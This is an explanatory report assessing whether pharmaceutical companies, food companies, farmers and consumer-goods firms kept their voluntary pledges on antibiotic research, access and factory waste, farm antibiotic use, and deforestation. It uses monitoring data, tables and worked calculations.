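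Small companies have filled part of the gap. The eight in the Benchmark had 18 projects, and six had at least one innovative project. But they have far less money than large companies to take a drug through trials and sell it worldwide. One small developer, Pulmocide, dropped out of the Benchmark in January 2026 after ending the trial of its only assessed drug.

More than 20 large companies responded to this weakness in July 2020 by jointly announcing the AMR Action Fund, which was to invest about $1 billion in smaller developers and help bring two to four new antibiotics to patients by 2030. Unlike the Declaration, the fund has a sum, a target and a deadline. One of its first investments, in 2022, went to the American company Venatorx. Venatorx's main antibiotic, cefepime-taniborbactam, was still awaiting a regulator's decision when the Foundation compiled its 2026 findings.

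Companies have won approval for new antibiotics since the pledge, but these successes are weak evidence that it had any effect. GSK's gepotidacin is the first oral antibiotic from a new class for uncomplicated urinary infections in nearly 30 years. In December 2025 it was also approved for gonorrhoea, as was Innoviva's zoliflodacin. Innoviva developed zoliflodacin with a non-profit, the Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership. Pharmaceutical Executive reported that GSK already had the largest antimicrobial pipeline of the big companies in the first Benchmark, so it may have continued without the pledge.

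The research clause is so loose that a company with one vaccine project could claim to be keeping it. The companies that left the field stopped the work they had said they were doing. Governments mostly failed to provide the new market that the signatories had asked for, which explains the exits, but the companies had not made their commitment to invest formally conditional on government payments.

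The overall figures show no sign that the pledge led companies to do more than they would have done without it. Large companies had been leaving antibiotics for years before 2016, so the decline might have been steeper without the pledge, but neither monitor has evidence of this. The outcome is poor, with the Foundation counting just 15 innovative candidates across all the large and small companies it assessed.

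### Access

The access clause should be easier to keep than the promise of research because it concerns medicines that companies already sell or are about to sell. In the Alliance's first survey, three-quarters of the respondents with relevant products on the market reported having some policy or strategy on access. In the second, 80% of members with commercial products did, but neither figure measures whether patients received the drugs.

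Registration with a national regulator is a better indicator, since a company normally needs it before selling a medicine in a country. On average, the large companies had registered each of their assessed products in 24 of the 113 low- and middle-income countries the Benchmark covers, and the generic makers had registered each off-patent medicine in nine. Access is worse for children. In 17 countries of sub-Saharan Africa, none of the companies had registered a child-friendly version of any antimicrobial the Foundation checked.

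The main improvement since 2021 is in the large companies' patented medicines, whose average rose from 11 countries to 16. This increase may slightly overstate the improvement, because the Foundation added 11 countries to its list in the meantime.

The Access to Medicine Foundation also cites an estimate of access to treatment in 2019, three years after the pledges. In eight countries, including India, Brazil and South Africa, about 1.4 million people had infections with a group of bacteria that resist carbapenems, powerful antibiotics often used when others fail. There were enough suitable antibiotics to treat 6.9% of these people.

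The signatories promised to "work with" others on access and to "support" it, so nearly any activity counts as compliance. Companies have widened access to some medicines, but the gains are small. The pledge may have contributed to them, but there is no comparison group to show whether it did. Most patients in poor countries with highly resistant infections are still far from having the access the companies said they wanted.

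### Appropriate use

The Roadmap's signatories had until the end of 2017 to examine their promotion of antibiotics and stop anything that encouraged careless use. This was entirely within their control and needed no government money. The AMR Industry Alliance reported that 70% of the companies in its first survey "have examined, or are intending to examine" their promotional activities. That figure cannot show how many signatories met the deadline, because it includes companies that had not begun and many respondents had never signed the Roadmap.

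The way companies pay their sales staff is a useful check on their promises. A representative whose bonus rises with the volume of antibiotics sold has a reason to encourage unnecessary prescriptions. In the Declaration, the companies asked governments to remove similar rewards for doctors and pharmacists. But in the 2018 Benchmark, GSK was one of only two companies that had fully separated their own sales bonuses from sales volume. By 2020, ten of the 30 companies assessed had taken steps to separate them, up from five, according to PharmaNewsIntelligence's *GlaxoSmithKline Leads Group Combatting Antimicrobial Resistance*. In 2026 the Foundation found no significant progress among the large companies since 2021.

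The early improvement is some of the better evidence that outside attention changed behaviour, but it doesn't show that the pledge caused it. The Foundation began publishing grades on this practice in 2018, and companies may have changed their bonuses to earn a better grade.

The clause on surveillance, meaning the tracking of resistant infections, also has a gap. Signatories promised to continue sharing the data "we generate". Two of them, Johnson & Johnson and Sanofi, have since ended their surveillance programmes, so they generate less data to share. Arguably this does not break the promise, but it leaves public health bodies with less information, which is the opposite of what the clause was meant to achieve.

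How carefully antibiotics are used depends mainly on doctors, patients, pharmacies and the rules on selling medicines. Farms matter too, but food companies made separate pledges about them. The AMR Industry Alliance's *2025 Year In Review* cites research that at least half of antimicrobial prescriptions worldwide are unnecessary or inappropriate. Much misuse clearly remains, but there is no matching figure for 2016 to show whether use has become more careful.

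### Factory waste

Factories that make antibiotics can release traces of them in wastewater. Even concentrations too low to kill ordinary bacteria may slow their growth, which lets resistant bacteria nearby multiply faster. The industry's limits are based on the predicted no-effect concentration (PNEC), an estimate of the level below which a drug should not favour resistant bacteria or harm life in the water. Each antibiotic has its own PNEC, and the AMR Industry Alliance reviews the list every year.

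To test a factory, an inspector needs to know how much of the drug leaves the site and how much water dilutes it. If M is the mass released each day, W the daily volume of waste water and R the daily flow of the river, the concentration in the river after complete mixing is

C = M ÷ (W + R)

Take a made-up factory that releases 2 grams of an antibiotic a day in 100 cubic metres of waste water. Inside the pipe, the concentration is 20 micrograms per litre. The river carries 9,900 cubic metres a day past the factory, so the 2 grams end up in 10,000 cubic metres of water, or 10 million litres:

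C = 2,000,000 micrograms ÷ 10,000,000 litres = 0.2 micrograms per litre

If the PNEC is 0.5 micrograms per litre, the factory meets the limit in the river, where the concentration is less than half of that. But the concentration in the waste pipe is 40 times the limit, and to meet it there, the factory would have to cut its release from 2 grams a day to 0.05 grams.

The result also depends on conditions outside the factory. If the river shrinks to 1,900 cubic metres a day in the dry season, the concentration rises to 1 microgram per litre, twice the limit, although the factory has changed nothing. If three identical factories share the river at its normal flow, each passes when it counts only its own waste, but together they raise the concentration to about 0.59 micrograms per litre, which is above the limit.

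In 2016 the industry had no common limits of this kind. The Roadmap companies agreed their shared framework on time and published the discharge targets two years early. In June 2022 the AMR Industry Alliance turned this work into a formal manufacturing standard with BSI, the British standards body, according to the Alliance's *Responsible Manufacturing* page. BSI has offered independent certification since 2023 and had issued 100 certificates, covering sites in more than 20 countries, by the end of 2025. The Alliance also revised the standard in 2025 to reflect new World Health Organization guidance.

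The surveys suggest that factories followed the rules more closely over time. In the 2020 report, 44% of members' own sites met the framework in full, and members had passed its requirements on to just over half of their more than 900 suppliers. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reported a later finding that 87% of the assessed products from members' sites met the discharge targets. According to the AMR Industry Alliance's *Fourth Progress Report*, members' own factories complied with the framework's criteria over 90% of the time in the 2023 survey, and their suppliers did so over 50% of the time. These percentages don't form an exact trend, because they measure slightly different things and the membership changed between surveys.

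The gap between members' own factories and their suppliers matters because a company can buy its antibiotics from a plant it does not control. The 2026 Benchmark examined 17 companies on this point. Seven reported that everything they made in-house met the limits, and three of these, Aurobindo, GSK and Sandoz, reported the same for all their suppliers. Shionogi reported 73% for its suppliers and Fresenius Kabi 86%. Nine of the 17 gave no details about their suppliers.

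The number of companies reporting on suppliers doubled from four in 2021 to eight in 2026. The set of companies changed here too, as two of the eight, Hikma and Sandoz, were new to the Benchmark. Of the other six, three had already reported in 2021, while Fresenius Kabi, Teva and Viatris had submitted no data that year. Disclosure therefore also doubled among these six, so the addition of better companies does not fully explain the improvement.

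All of these companies checked the river after their waste was diluted, as the Alliance's standard allows. None reported meeting the limits at the end of the pipe, as the World Health Organization recommends. As the worked example shows, a company can report full compliance in the river while its undiluted waste is far over the limit.

Nine of the 17 companies signed the Roadmap or descend from a signatory (Sandoz was part of Novartis, and Viatris grew out of Mylan). Five of the nine reported full compliance in their own factories, compared with two of the other eight. This rough comparison hints that the pledge may have led companies to do more than they otherwise would have, but with so few companies, chance could easily produce a gap this large. The comparison may also miss part of the pledge's effect, because the companies outside the Roadmap that reported compliance, such as Aurobindo,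 used the industry's standard too.

A stronger argument is that the signatories' targets gave buyers, auditors and investors a common test that had not existed before. No global regulation limits antibiotics in factory waste, and the World Health Organization published guidance only in 2024, so the industry's targets filled the gap for several years. Governments, investors and customers were also pressing for cleaner factories, and some companies would probably have acted anyway. Still, it is hard to see how so many would have adopted the same limits so soon without an agreement. Of the four clauses, this one has the best case that the pledge changed what companies did, and the clearest record of companies meeting its deadlines.

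The promise on waste water was also the cheapest to keep, because it didn't require a company to spend years developing a drug that it expected to sell at a loss.

Its effect on resistance is unknown, because neither monitor measures whether resistant bacteria have become less common downstream of the factories. The AMR Industry Alliance's members also make only about a third of the world's antibiotics by sales. And most of the medicine that reaches the environment has first passed through patients, as the Alliance itself points out, so no factory standard can address the largest source.

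## Have food companies and farmers kept their pledges to use fewer antibiotics?

Nunan's *AMR Awareness Week* (2026) estimates that livestock receive about 70% of the world's antibiotics. Farmers use the drugs to treat sick animals, to prevent disease in crowded barns and, in some countries, to make healthy animals grow faster. American restaurant chains and meat producers have promised chicken raised with fewer antibiotics or none. Britain's livestock industries set themselves voluntary targets for each species, while Dutch farmers work under industry agreements backed by national targets and legal obligations. Farm antibiotic sales have fallen in all three countries, but the strictest American promises did not last.

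### Two standards for chicken

The American companies chose between two standards. Under "no antibiotics ever", farmers may never give a bird antibiotics. "No antibiotics important to human medicine" bans only the drugs that doctors rely on to treat people.

In practice, the main difference is that only the looser standard allows ionophores, a group of antibiotics that poultry farmers add to feed. These drugs mainly control coccidiosis, a parasitic gut disease, and neither the World Health Organization nor the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers them important for human medicine, as CIDRAP's *Tyson to drop 'No Antibiotics Ever' label from some chicken products* explains.

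Tyson Foods, the largest American chicken producer, has twice lost or dropped an antibiotic-free claim over ionophores. In 2007 the US Department of Agriculture approved the label "raised without antibiotics" for its chicken, then withdrew approval after reconsidering the ionophores in the feed. Two competitors sued, and a federal court ordered Tyson to stop using the claim in its advertising, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *Tyson must stop advertising chicken as raised without antibiotics* (2008). In 2017 Tyson announced that it had eliminated all antibiotics from its own-brand chicken, but in 2023 it put ionophores back into some of its birds' feed and moved to the looser label. In a June 2023 statement quoted in Food Processing's *Tyson Alters Antibiotics Strategy, Labeling* (2023), the company argued that "arbitrary reduction targets" were bad for animals,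 people and ecosystems.

The restaurant chain Chick-fil-A promised in February 2014 that all its restaurants would serve only chicken raised without antibiotics within five years, according to Nation's Restaurant News' *Chick-fil-A shifts its antibiotics free commitment*. WATTAgNet's *Chick-fil-A changes antibiotic use policy for chicken* reports that the chain completed the change in 2019. In March 2024, however, it announced that it would adopt the looser standard, saying it doubted that it could buy enough chicken raised to the stricter one. Tyson's retreat may have reduced the supply, since Tyson is the largest producer.

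Michigan Public's *Chick-fil-A will begin using some antibiotics in its chicken again* (2024) lists Panera, Subway and McDonald's among the chains that made similar pledges around the same time. McDonald's chose the looser standard for its American chicken from the start, in 2015. Panera later moved away from antibiotic-free chicken because supply was limited, according to Sumability's *Chick-fil-A to Allow Some Antibiotic Use in Chicken Supply in 2024*. That brief news summary is weak evidence and gives no date for Panera's change.

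Chick-fil-A kept its promise on time but abandoned it five years later. The looser standard still excludes the drugs that doctors need most, so the retreat matters less for resistance in people than it might seem. The retreat was also easy to see, because a company that promises "no antibiotics ever" has to change its label when it loosens its standard. A drug company that promised in 2016 to "support" careful use could do less without anyone noticing.

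### American sales and the 2017 rule

The FDA publishes yearly sales of medically important antibiotics for livestock, using figures that drug companies must report by law. Sales peaked in 2015, fell by nearly half by 2017, and then stayed fairly steady, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Sales of Antibiotics for Farm Animals Spiked in 2024*. In 2023 they were 6.1 million kilograms, 37% below the peak, according to CIDRAP's *FDA report shows small decline in sales of antibiotics for food-producing animals* (2024).

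Sales rose by 16% in 2024, according to the FDA. That implies a total of about 7.1 million kilograms, which is 27% below the peak, and means that a single year reversed more than a quarter of the earlier reduction. Steve Roach, who campaigns for tighter limits on farm antibiotics, called it "the biggest increase we've ever seen". In an earlier report, the FDA (2023) noted that sales can fluctuate with animals' health and the number of animals on farms.

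Two changes could explain the original fall. Food companies were altering what they bought, and in 2017 the FDA ended the use of medically important antibiotics to make healthy animals gain weight faster (growth promotion). The timing fits the FDA's rule better. A ban should produce one large drop and then a plateau, which is roughly what happened if farmers and drug companies began adjusting before the rule took effect. The company pledges should have produced a slower decline, because Chick-fil-A did not finish its switch until 2019.

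The Tyson and Chick-fil-A promises also covered only chicken, while the national total includes cattle, pigs and turkeys, so even complete success in chicken could be hard to see in that total. Food Safety News' *Tyson Foods to remove No Antibiotics Ever label by end of year* (2023) credits Tyson and other companies with contributing to a significant reduction in antibiotic use in poultry. That is plausible, because a chicken farmer who would lose a large customer by using a drug has a strong reason to stop. But the growth-promotion rule applied to chickens too, so the reduction could have come from the rule, the pledges or both. A difference-in-differences study could help separate their effects by comparing the change in chicken, where buyers had made many promises, with the change in an animal where they had made few. The national figures are stronger evidence that the FDA's rule worked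 than that the pledges did.

### What sales figures leave out

Sales are an imperfect measure of use. A farmer may keep a drug until the following year or throw it away when it expires. Sales records also don't always show which animals received a product approved for several species. Total sales rise when farmers keep more animals, so British officials divide the weight of the drugs sold by the weight of the livestock.

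That correction does not solve another problem, which is that some antibiotics work at much lower doses than others. Suppose a vet treats 10,000 kilograms of pigs for five days with a drug that requires 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight each day. The farm needs

10,000 × 5 × 50 = 2,500,000 milligrams, or 2.5 kilograms.

If the vet switches to a drug that requires 5 milligrams per kilogram, the farm needs 0.25 kilograms. Sales fall by 90%, although the pigs are treated for just as many days. If doctors depend on the second drug, the switch may even increase the danger to people.

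### Britain's targets for each species

In Britain, an industry body, the Responsible Use of Medicines in Agriculture Alliance (RUMA), runs a Targets Task Force. According to RUMA, a specialist vet and a leading farmer represent each livestock sector, and each sector sets its own targets. Government regulators attend as observers. The first targets came out in 2017, a second set covered 2020 to 2024, and the current set runs to 2029.

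The government's Veterinary Medicines Directorate (VMD) publishes two kinds of data on the results, antibiotic sales and antibiotic use. Drug companies have had to report their sales to the VMD since 2005. The livestock industries collect the figures on use and provide them voluntarily, so they are less independent than the sales figures but much more specific to each species. The pig data covered 98% of British production in 2025 and the meat-poultry data 83%. The sales figures provide a partial check on the industry figures, because a big increase in use by a large industry would almost certainly raise sales too.

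The table combines figures from the VMD's *UK-VARSS 2024 Highlights* with the 2025 results in EconoTimes' *UK Food-Producing Animal Antibiotic Sales Rise 2%, Still 56% Below 2014* (2026). Sales and pig use are in milligrams of antibiotic per kilogram of animal. The last column gives the share of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, from healthy pigs and poultry that resisted at least three classes of antibiotic. Each figure in that column covers two years, beginning with the year shown.

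| Year | Sales, all food animals | Use in pigs | *E. coli* resistant to three or more classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 36.0 | No data | 56.7% |
| 2016 | 22.9 | 105.8 | 45.1% |
| 2018 | 17.9 | 63.9 | 36.1% |
| 2020 | 18.7 | 61.0 | 30.9% |
| 2022 | 15.7 | 41.5 | 26.8% |
| 2024 | 15.6 | 50.0 | 29.0% |
| 2025 | 15.9 | 44.8 | No data |

Antibiotic sales in 2025 were 56% lower than in 2014. Sales of the antibiotics most critical to human medicine fell further, by 82%, so farmers did not achieve the overall reduction by switching to those drugs. Antibiotic use in pigs has fallen 72% since 2015 according to both industry and VMD figures. FarmingUK's *UK pig antibiotic use down 72% in a decade* (2026) gives an industry figure of 77.2 milligrams per kilogram for 2025, much higher than the VMD's 44.8, because the VMD now uses different animal weights in its calculation.

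However, the targets cannot explain most of the national reduction. About two-thirds of the fall in sales between 2014 and 2025 had happened by the end of 2016, before the task force published its first targets. eFeedLink's *UK sets new farm antibiotic targets* (2017) reported that sales were already at a record low when the targets were published.

Earlier voluntary efforts may deserve some of the credit. In 2012 the poultry-meat industry banned certain cephalosporins and promised to reduce its use of fluoroquinolones. Both are classes of antibiotics that doctors also use. Fluoroquinolone use then rose until 2014, according to the *EMA and EFSA Joint Scientific Opinion on measures to reduce the need to use antimicrobial agents in animal husbandry*, a review by two European agencies. After the companies revised their plans, use fell by 48% in one year. The industry made progress only after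 noticing that its first attempt was failing, and it could notice this only because it was collecting data.

The pig industry passed its second target early but missed it at the deadline, so the date of assessment matters. The target was to reduce use by 30% between 2020 and 2024. Euromeat News' *AHDB* reported that the industry had passed this mark in 2022, and the VMD's figures confirm that use that year was 32% below the 2020 level. But use then rose, and in 2024 it was only 18% below the 2020 level.

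Pig farmers are aiming for a further 20% cut in antibiotic use by 2028, according to Vet Times (2025). If the cut is measured from 2024, the target is 40 milligrams per kilogram, barely below their 2022 level. Several targets for poultry meat, laying hens, salmon and trout are unchanged from the previous cycle. The animal welfare minister, Baroness Hayman, said that "the easy wins are behind us".

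### The Netherlands

The Dutch programme depends less on goodwill. Since 2011 the Netherlands has compared individual farms' antibiotic use with benchmarks, and since 2014 it has done the same for vets' prescriptions. Farms and vets above a set "action level" must change their practices, according to the European Medicines Agency. Farm benchmarks identify heavy users, who could go unnoticed under a national or sector-wide target if average use were low.

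Dutch sales of veterinary antibiotics fell by 76.4% between 2009 and 2023, to 117 tonnes, according to Wageningen University & Research's *MARAN 2024 decline in antibiotic resistance in animals is levelling off*. By then use had stabilised in most sectors. It stayed about the same in 2024, according to *NethMap One Health 2025*, from the Dutch public health institute RIVM.

The Dutch authorities also count daily doses, roughly the number of days a year on which the average animal receives an antibiotic. This avoids comparing strong and weak drugs by weight. By this measure, total livestock use fell by another 6.8% in 2025, but use in broilers (chickens raised for meat) rose by 24.7%, from 5.2 daily doses to 6.5. PoultryMed's *Dutch Poultry Sector Faces Setback as Broiler Antibiotic Use Surges in 2025* (2026) reports that 56% of conventional broiler farms were above the action threshold. Antibiotic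 use can therefore rise even in a system with obligations, although the Dutch authorities at least know which farms have to respond.

Sales of farm antibiotics, measured by total weight, fell by 76% in the Netherlands from 2009 to 2023, by 57% in the United Kingdom from 2014 to 2024 and by about 27% in the United States from 2015 to 2024. The biggest fall came in the Netherlands, where farmers faced the clearest obligations. But three countries are too few to establish a cause. They also started in different years and from different levels of use, and a country with heavy use has more unnecessary use to cut. Still, Britain's record shows that livestock industries can make and maintain large cuts under voluntary targets, at least when the government publishes the results.

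### Can strict pledges harm sick animals?

A farmer who has promised never to use antibiotics loses the label, and any extra money it brings, by treating a sick flock. The farmer therefore has a reason to wait too long, even though withholding treatment lets the birds suffer and may allow the disease to spread. RUMA, whose motto is "as little as possible, as much as necessary", raises a similar concern about targets that keep getting lower. It argues that in sectors where use is already low, further reductions could harm animal welfare.

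Campaigners reply that farmers often need antibiotics because of the way they keep their animals. Crowding and poor hygiene help infections spread, so a farm that improves its conditions can use fewer drugs without leaving sick animals untreated. European Union law prohibits farmers from using antibiotics to make up for poor hygiene or husbandry, but Nunan sees little evidence that countries apply this rule properly.

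The objection is persuasive against a complete ban on antibiotics but much weaker against a reduction target. British farmers could still treat outbreaks, and RUMA (2025) acknowledged that use rose in some sectors when disease struck. The looser American standard falls between the two. Chick-fil-A's suppliers may now treat sick birds with antibiotics meant only for animals (CIDRAP, *Chick-Fil-A to modify its policy on antibiotic use*), but if a bird needs a drug that people also use, the farmer faces the same choice as under a complete ban. Records of illness and deaths on farms before and after they adopted each standard would show how often this happens.

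### Resistance in animals and people

Resistance in British livestock fell along with antibiotic use. The share of *E. coli* resistant to at least three classes of drug dropped from 56.7% in 2014–15 to 26.6% in 2023–24, then rose to 29.0% in the latest period. The VMD cautioned that one increase does not establish a new trend.

The Dutch study *Flattening Patterns of Antimicrobial Resistance Levels in Indicator E. coli* (Dame‐Korevaar, Kuiper and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in more than 12,000 samples of *E. coli* from broilers, pigs and veal calves. Resistance to most antibiotics fell between 2010 and 2018, then levelled off for several drugs in broilers and pigs from 2019 to 2023.

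These parallel trends suggest that using fewer antibiotics reduced resistance, and some narrower cases strengthen the evidence. In 2007 more than 20% of *E. coli* from Dutch broilers resisted cefotaxime, an antibiotic used in people. Dutch hatcheries had been using ceftiofur, a closely related drug, and had to stop in 2010. By 2014 resistance had dropped to 2.9%, according to the review *Overview of Evidence of Antimicrobial Use and Antimicrobial Resistance in the Food Chain*. In British pigs, use and resistance rose together. Farmers more than tripled their use of aminoglycosides between 2015 and 2024, and the share of *E. coli* samples from sick pigs that resisted neomycin, an aminoglycoside, rose from 3.9% in 2014 to 14% in 2024.

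But resistance does not always fall when farmers stop using a drug. British poultry farmers now use almost no fluoroquinolones. Yet in *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, resistance to the fluoroquinolone ciprofloxacin rose from 43.6% to 70% in samples from broilers between 2014 and 2024. Farmers can therefore keep a pledge to use fewer antibiotics without reversing the resistance that earlier use helped to create.

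There is no sign of a comparable improvement in people. The UK Health Security Agency's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025* (2026) reports that resistance "continues to worsen". The UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found in *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025) that there had been progress in reducing antibiotic use in animals but very little in reducing resistant infections in people. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, reports that bacteria that cause urinary and skin infections became more resistant in the Netherlands in 2024.

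The cuts on farms may still have helped, since resistance in people might have risen faster without them. But farms are only one source of resistance. The MPs' report also cites how many antibiotics people take, how well the public understands resistance and how often people travel abroad, none of which a livestock pledge can change.

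## What became of the promises to end deforestation by 2020?

The two broadest forest pledges missed their 2020 goals. The board of the Consumer Goods Forum resolved in 2010 to help achieve zero net deforestation, and the endorsers of the New York Declaration on Forests promised in 2014 to halve the loss of natural forest. Neither pledge assigned a share of its goal to any company or country, whereas British livestock industries each have their own antibiotic target. New goals have since replaced both pledges' goals, and outside monitors now track companies individually.

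### The Consumer Goods Forum

The Consumer Goods Forum's board adopted the resolution on behalf of all the members. The Forum later said its task was to "encourage and inspire" them to act. In the resolution, the board also promised "specific, time bound and cost effective action plans" for palm oil, soy, beef, and paper and board, along with funding schemes to help forested countries conserve their forests.

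The resolution set a goal of zero net deforestation with no stated limit on its scope, which most readers would take to mean the world's forests. In a later post, the Consumer Goods Forum wrote that the resolution had committed members to zero net deforestation "in key commodity supply chains". This narrower goal is easier to check because it concerns what a company buys, but every member could achieve it while other buyers' suppliers kept clearing forest.

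By 2019 it was clear that companies would miss the goal. CDP, a non-profit that collects companies' environmental disclosures, called it "impossible" (Holder, 2019, *Consumer goods sector's 2020 deforestation goal 'impossible' to meet, CDP warns*). According to the trade publication Just Food, the commodity trader Cargill said that summer that the industry was unlikely to succeed, and Nestlé admitted in October that it would miss its own 2020 goal.

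The Forum's managing director, Wai-Chan Chan, said many members had made progress, but "taking action on individual supply chains alone does not drive the transformation needed". He said members had relied heavily on certification, which turned out not to be enough. His explanation is a reasonable account of leakage, but it doesn't explain why companies such as Nestlé had also failed to eliminate deforestation from their own purchases.

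In 2020, 17 of the largest members, including Nestlé, Unilever, Walmart and Tesco, formed the Forest Positive Coalition of Action. They said they would ask suppliers to apply forest rules across their whole business, not only to the goods sold to coalition members, which addresses the weakness Chan described. They also promised to work on conservation in producing regions, engage with governments and report regularly. The coalition set no number or date for any of these four actions. At launch, it covered palm oil, soy, and paper and packaging, but not beef, which had been on the 2010 list.

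### The New York Declaration

The Declaration put forest loss at 13 million hectares a year, so halving it would have meant about 6.5 million. Mongabay's *Global goal of zero deforestation by 2030 is severely off track* (2025) reports that deforestation averaged 8.3 million hectares a year in 2018–2020. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which measures deforestation differently, estimated 10.9 million hectares a year for 2015–2025 (Eco-Business, *UN report*). Both figures are above the target. The apparent fall from 13 million to 8.3 million is not a reliable measure of progress, because the two figures may not count the same things. The UN agency's own series also shows that deforestation was almost 7 million hectares a year higher in the 1990s, so it had long been declining before anyone signed the Declaration.

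The record looks worse for natural forest, which is what the promise concerned. The tropics lost 4.3 million hectares of primary forest in 2025, according to satellite data in the World Resources Institute's *Tropical Rainforest Loss Slowed in 2025, but Fire is a Growing Threat*. This was 36% less than in 2024, a year of extreme fires, but 46% more than a decade earlier. These figures include forest lost to fire, for which commodity companies may bear little responsibility.

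The Forest Declaration Assessment, a yearly review by research and campaign groups, found that companies kept making new commitments, but that these varied in scope and ambition. It also found that companies struggled to trace goods to their source.

Governments renewed the 2030 goal at the Glasgow climate summit in 2021 but dropped the halfway target, which had been missed. The separate aim of eliminating deforestation from farm commodity production by 2020 became a UN target for 2025. In November 2026 the Brazilian presidency of the COP30 climate summit added a roadmap for halting and reversing deforestation (Wright 2026, *Nature4Climate policy experts react to the launch of the global forest roadmap*).

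The Forest Declaration Assessment (2025) measures progress towards 2030 from the 2018–2020 average. The allowed loss falls each year by a tenth of that average, reaching zero in 2030:

allowed loss in year *t* = 8.3 × (2030 − *t*) ÷ 10 million hectares

This gives a maximum of about 5.0 million hectares for 2024, but the world lost 8.1 million, 63% more. For 2025 the maximum is 4.15 million. *Global deforestation falls 15 per cent, but world remains off track* (Nitnaware, 2026) puts deforestation that year at just over 7 million hectares, 15% below the baseline. That is 70% above the maximum, as *Un nuevo estudio revela que el incumplimiento del objetivo de lograr cero* (Argentina Forestal, 2026) reports.

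So the world went further "off track" in the year with the sharpest fall in deforestation since the baseline. In hectares, the excess shrank slightly, from 3.1 million to 2.9 million. The percentage rose because the assessors divide the excess by the allowed loss, which is falling towards zero. If deforestation were still 7 million hectares in 2029, the world would be about 740% off track, even though it would have cleared no more forest that year than in 2025.

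Since 2021 the world has lost 10.7 million hectares of forest that would still be standing if deforestation had followed the line. In 2025 deforestation was 33% below the baseline in tropical Latin America and the Caribbean, but it continued to rise in tropical Africa. Global Canopy, a British non-profit that monitors companies, credited an earlier fall in the Brazilian Amazon to the government's enforcement of the law.

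### The 500 most influential companies

Global Canopy runs Forest 500, an annual assessment of the companies with the most influence over trade in nine commodities, including beef, soy, palm oil and timber. Its researchers read what each company publishes on its website. Commitments make up a quarter of the score, and implementation, reporting and verification make up the rest. The table compares the results from two Global Canopy reports, *Companies profit, forests fall* (2025) and *Data shows regulation drives action* (2026).

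| Group | 2024 assessment | 2025 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders: commitments for all their commodities and much stronger implementation than most | 16 (3%) | 19 (4%) |
| Late majority: partial commitments or weak implementation | 316 (63%) | 313 (63%) |
| Laggards: no deforestation commitment | 168 (34%) | 168 (34%) |

In the 2024 assessment, a quarter of the companies with commitments, about 83, published no evidence of implementing them. Together with the 168 companies without commitments, they make up roughly half of the 500. Only 22% of the 500 had adequate implementation for even one commodity.

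Coverage was also poor when the 2020 deadline arrived. That year, about 25% of the companies then in Forest 500 had a commitment for every commodity on which Global Canopy assessed them, up from 10% in 2014. The share reached 33% in 2023, then dropped to 27% in 2024, after Global Canopy had expanded the list from 350 companies to 500 and added cocoa, coffee and rubber. The number of companies with full commitments rose from 115 to 137, so the drop does not mean that companies abandoned their promises in large numbers.

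Companies tend to make promises about commodities that get public attention. In 2025, 76% of the companies assessed on palm oil had a deforestation commitment for it, compared with 39% for beef, the largest driver of deforestation. Forty percent of the palm oil companies reported that more than half of their supply involved no deforestation or conversion of other natural ecosystems, such as savanna, compared with 7% for beef and soy and none for rubber.

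Forest 500 is primarily a measure of transparency, according to Mongabay (2025), because its researchers rely on public documents. A company that acts without publishing anything scores badly, and one with good documents can score well despite problems in practice. The Indonesian palm oil company PT Citra Borneo Indah became a leader in 2025, although Global Canopy noted in the same report that it was linked to cases of non-compliance. Nestlé, also a leader, reported that at least 80% of its supply of five commodities was free of deforestation and conversion, but only 46% of its cocoa.

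### How the denominator changes the result

In 2025, 1,583 companies voluntarily told CDP how they manage deforestation linked to commodities. CDP analysed the answers with the Accountability Framework initiative (AFi), which publishes guidance on ethical supply chains. AFi's *New insights from the AFi and CDP show company progress on deforestation* (2026) states that 120 companies reported being at least 90% free of deforestation or conversion in every supply chain they disclosed. How large a share this is depends on which companies are included in the total.

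| Companies counted | Number | The 120 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All that disclosed | 1,583 | 8% |
| Those that said how much of their supply was free of deforestation or conversion | 647 | 19% |
| Those with comprehensive, high-quality disclosures | 275 | 44% |

Of the companies with good data, 44% have nearly solved the problem, but only 8% of all disclosing companies have shown that they have. An industry group could truthfully cite the 44% and a campaigner the 8%. The 44% is probably too high for companies in general, because a company with clean supply chains has more reason to trace them carefully and publish the result. The 8% may be too low for the companies that disclosed, since some of the others may have clean supplies that they have not measured. But it leaves out every company that ignored CDP, which may well be doing worse.

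Both monitors found that 8% of companies reported mostly clean supplies, but they used different thresholds and covered different supplies. In the 2024 Forest 500 assessment, companies had to report that more than 50% of their supplies were clean, across all the commodities on which Global Canopy assessed them. CDP required at least 90%, but only for the supply chains that companies chose to disclose. The fact that CDP found the same share at a much higher threshold is consistent with better companies being more likely to answer.

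The successes seem to be concentrated in timber, which accounts for 43% of the 2,636 supply chains that companies disclosed to CDP. Cattle products account for 11%. About 11% of the timber disclosures were both high in quality and more than 90% free of deforestation, compared with 3% for cattle and 2% for soy. Multiplying these rates by the number of disclosures suggests that timber made up about two-thirds of the disclosures that met both criteria, and cattle only about 4%.

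Between 2023 and 2025, the number of companies reporting how much of their supply was deforestation-free rose by 45%, from 445 to 647. This is progress in measurement, but some of the increase may reflect the record number of companies responding to CDP's questionnaire. Counting companies also gives small and large ones equal weight. Nestlé reported that 93% of its coffee was deforestation-free, but it buys so much that the remaining 7% came to more than 59,000 tonnes. Neither monitor measures whether the pledges reduced deforestation beyond what would have happened without them. That requires causal studies of particular pledges, such as those on palm oil and cattle.

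### How companies withdraw or rewrite a pledge

Companies can move their deadlines, and 49% of Forest 500 companies had at least one commitment to remove deforestation from their supply chains by 2025, five years after the original deadline for commodities. Global Canopy has declared the high-profile 2025 targets missed. That is very likely true of most of them, but Global Canopy's *Data points to EU forest law spurring action on key supply chains* (2026) reports that its researchers finished collecting data on 17 November 2025, and some targets, such as that of the chocolate maker Hershey, ran until 31 December. Companies' 2026 disclosures to CDP should give a fuller account.

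Companies sometimes adopt a stricter standard when they set a later deadline. The fashion company H&M published a policy in 2020 to use only deforestation-free leather by 2025. In 2024 it signed a joint pledge to buy only leather free of deforestation and conversion by 2030. The new pledge covers grasslands and wetlands as well as forests, and H&M's score for its commitments rose. But people who judge the company only by the new pledge may never ask whether it met the 2025 target.

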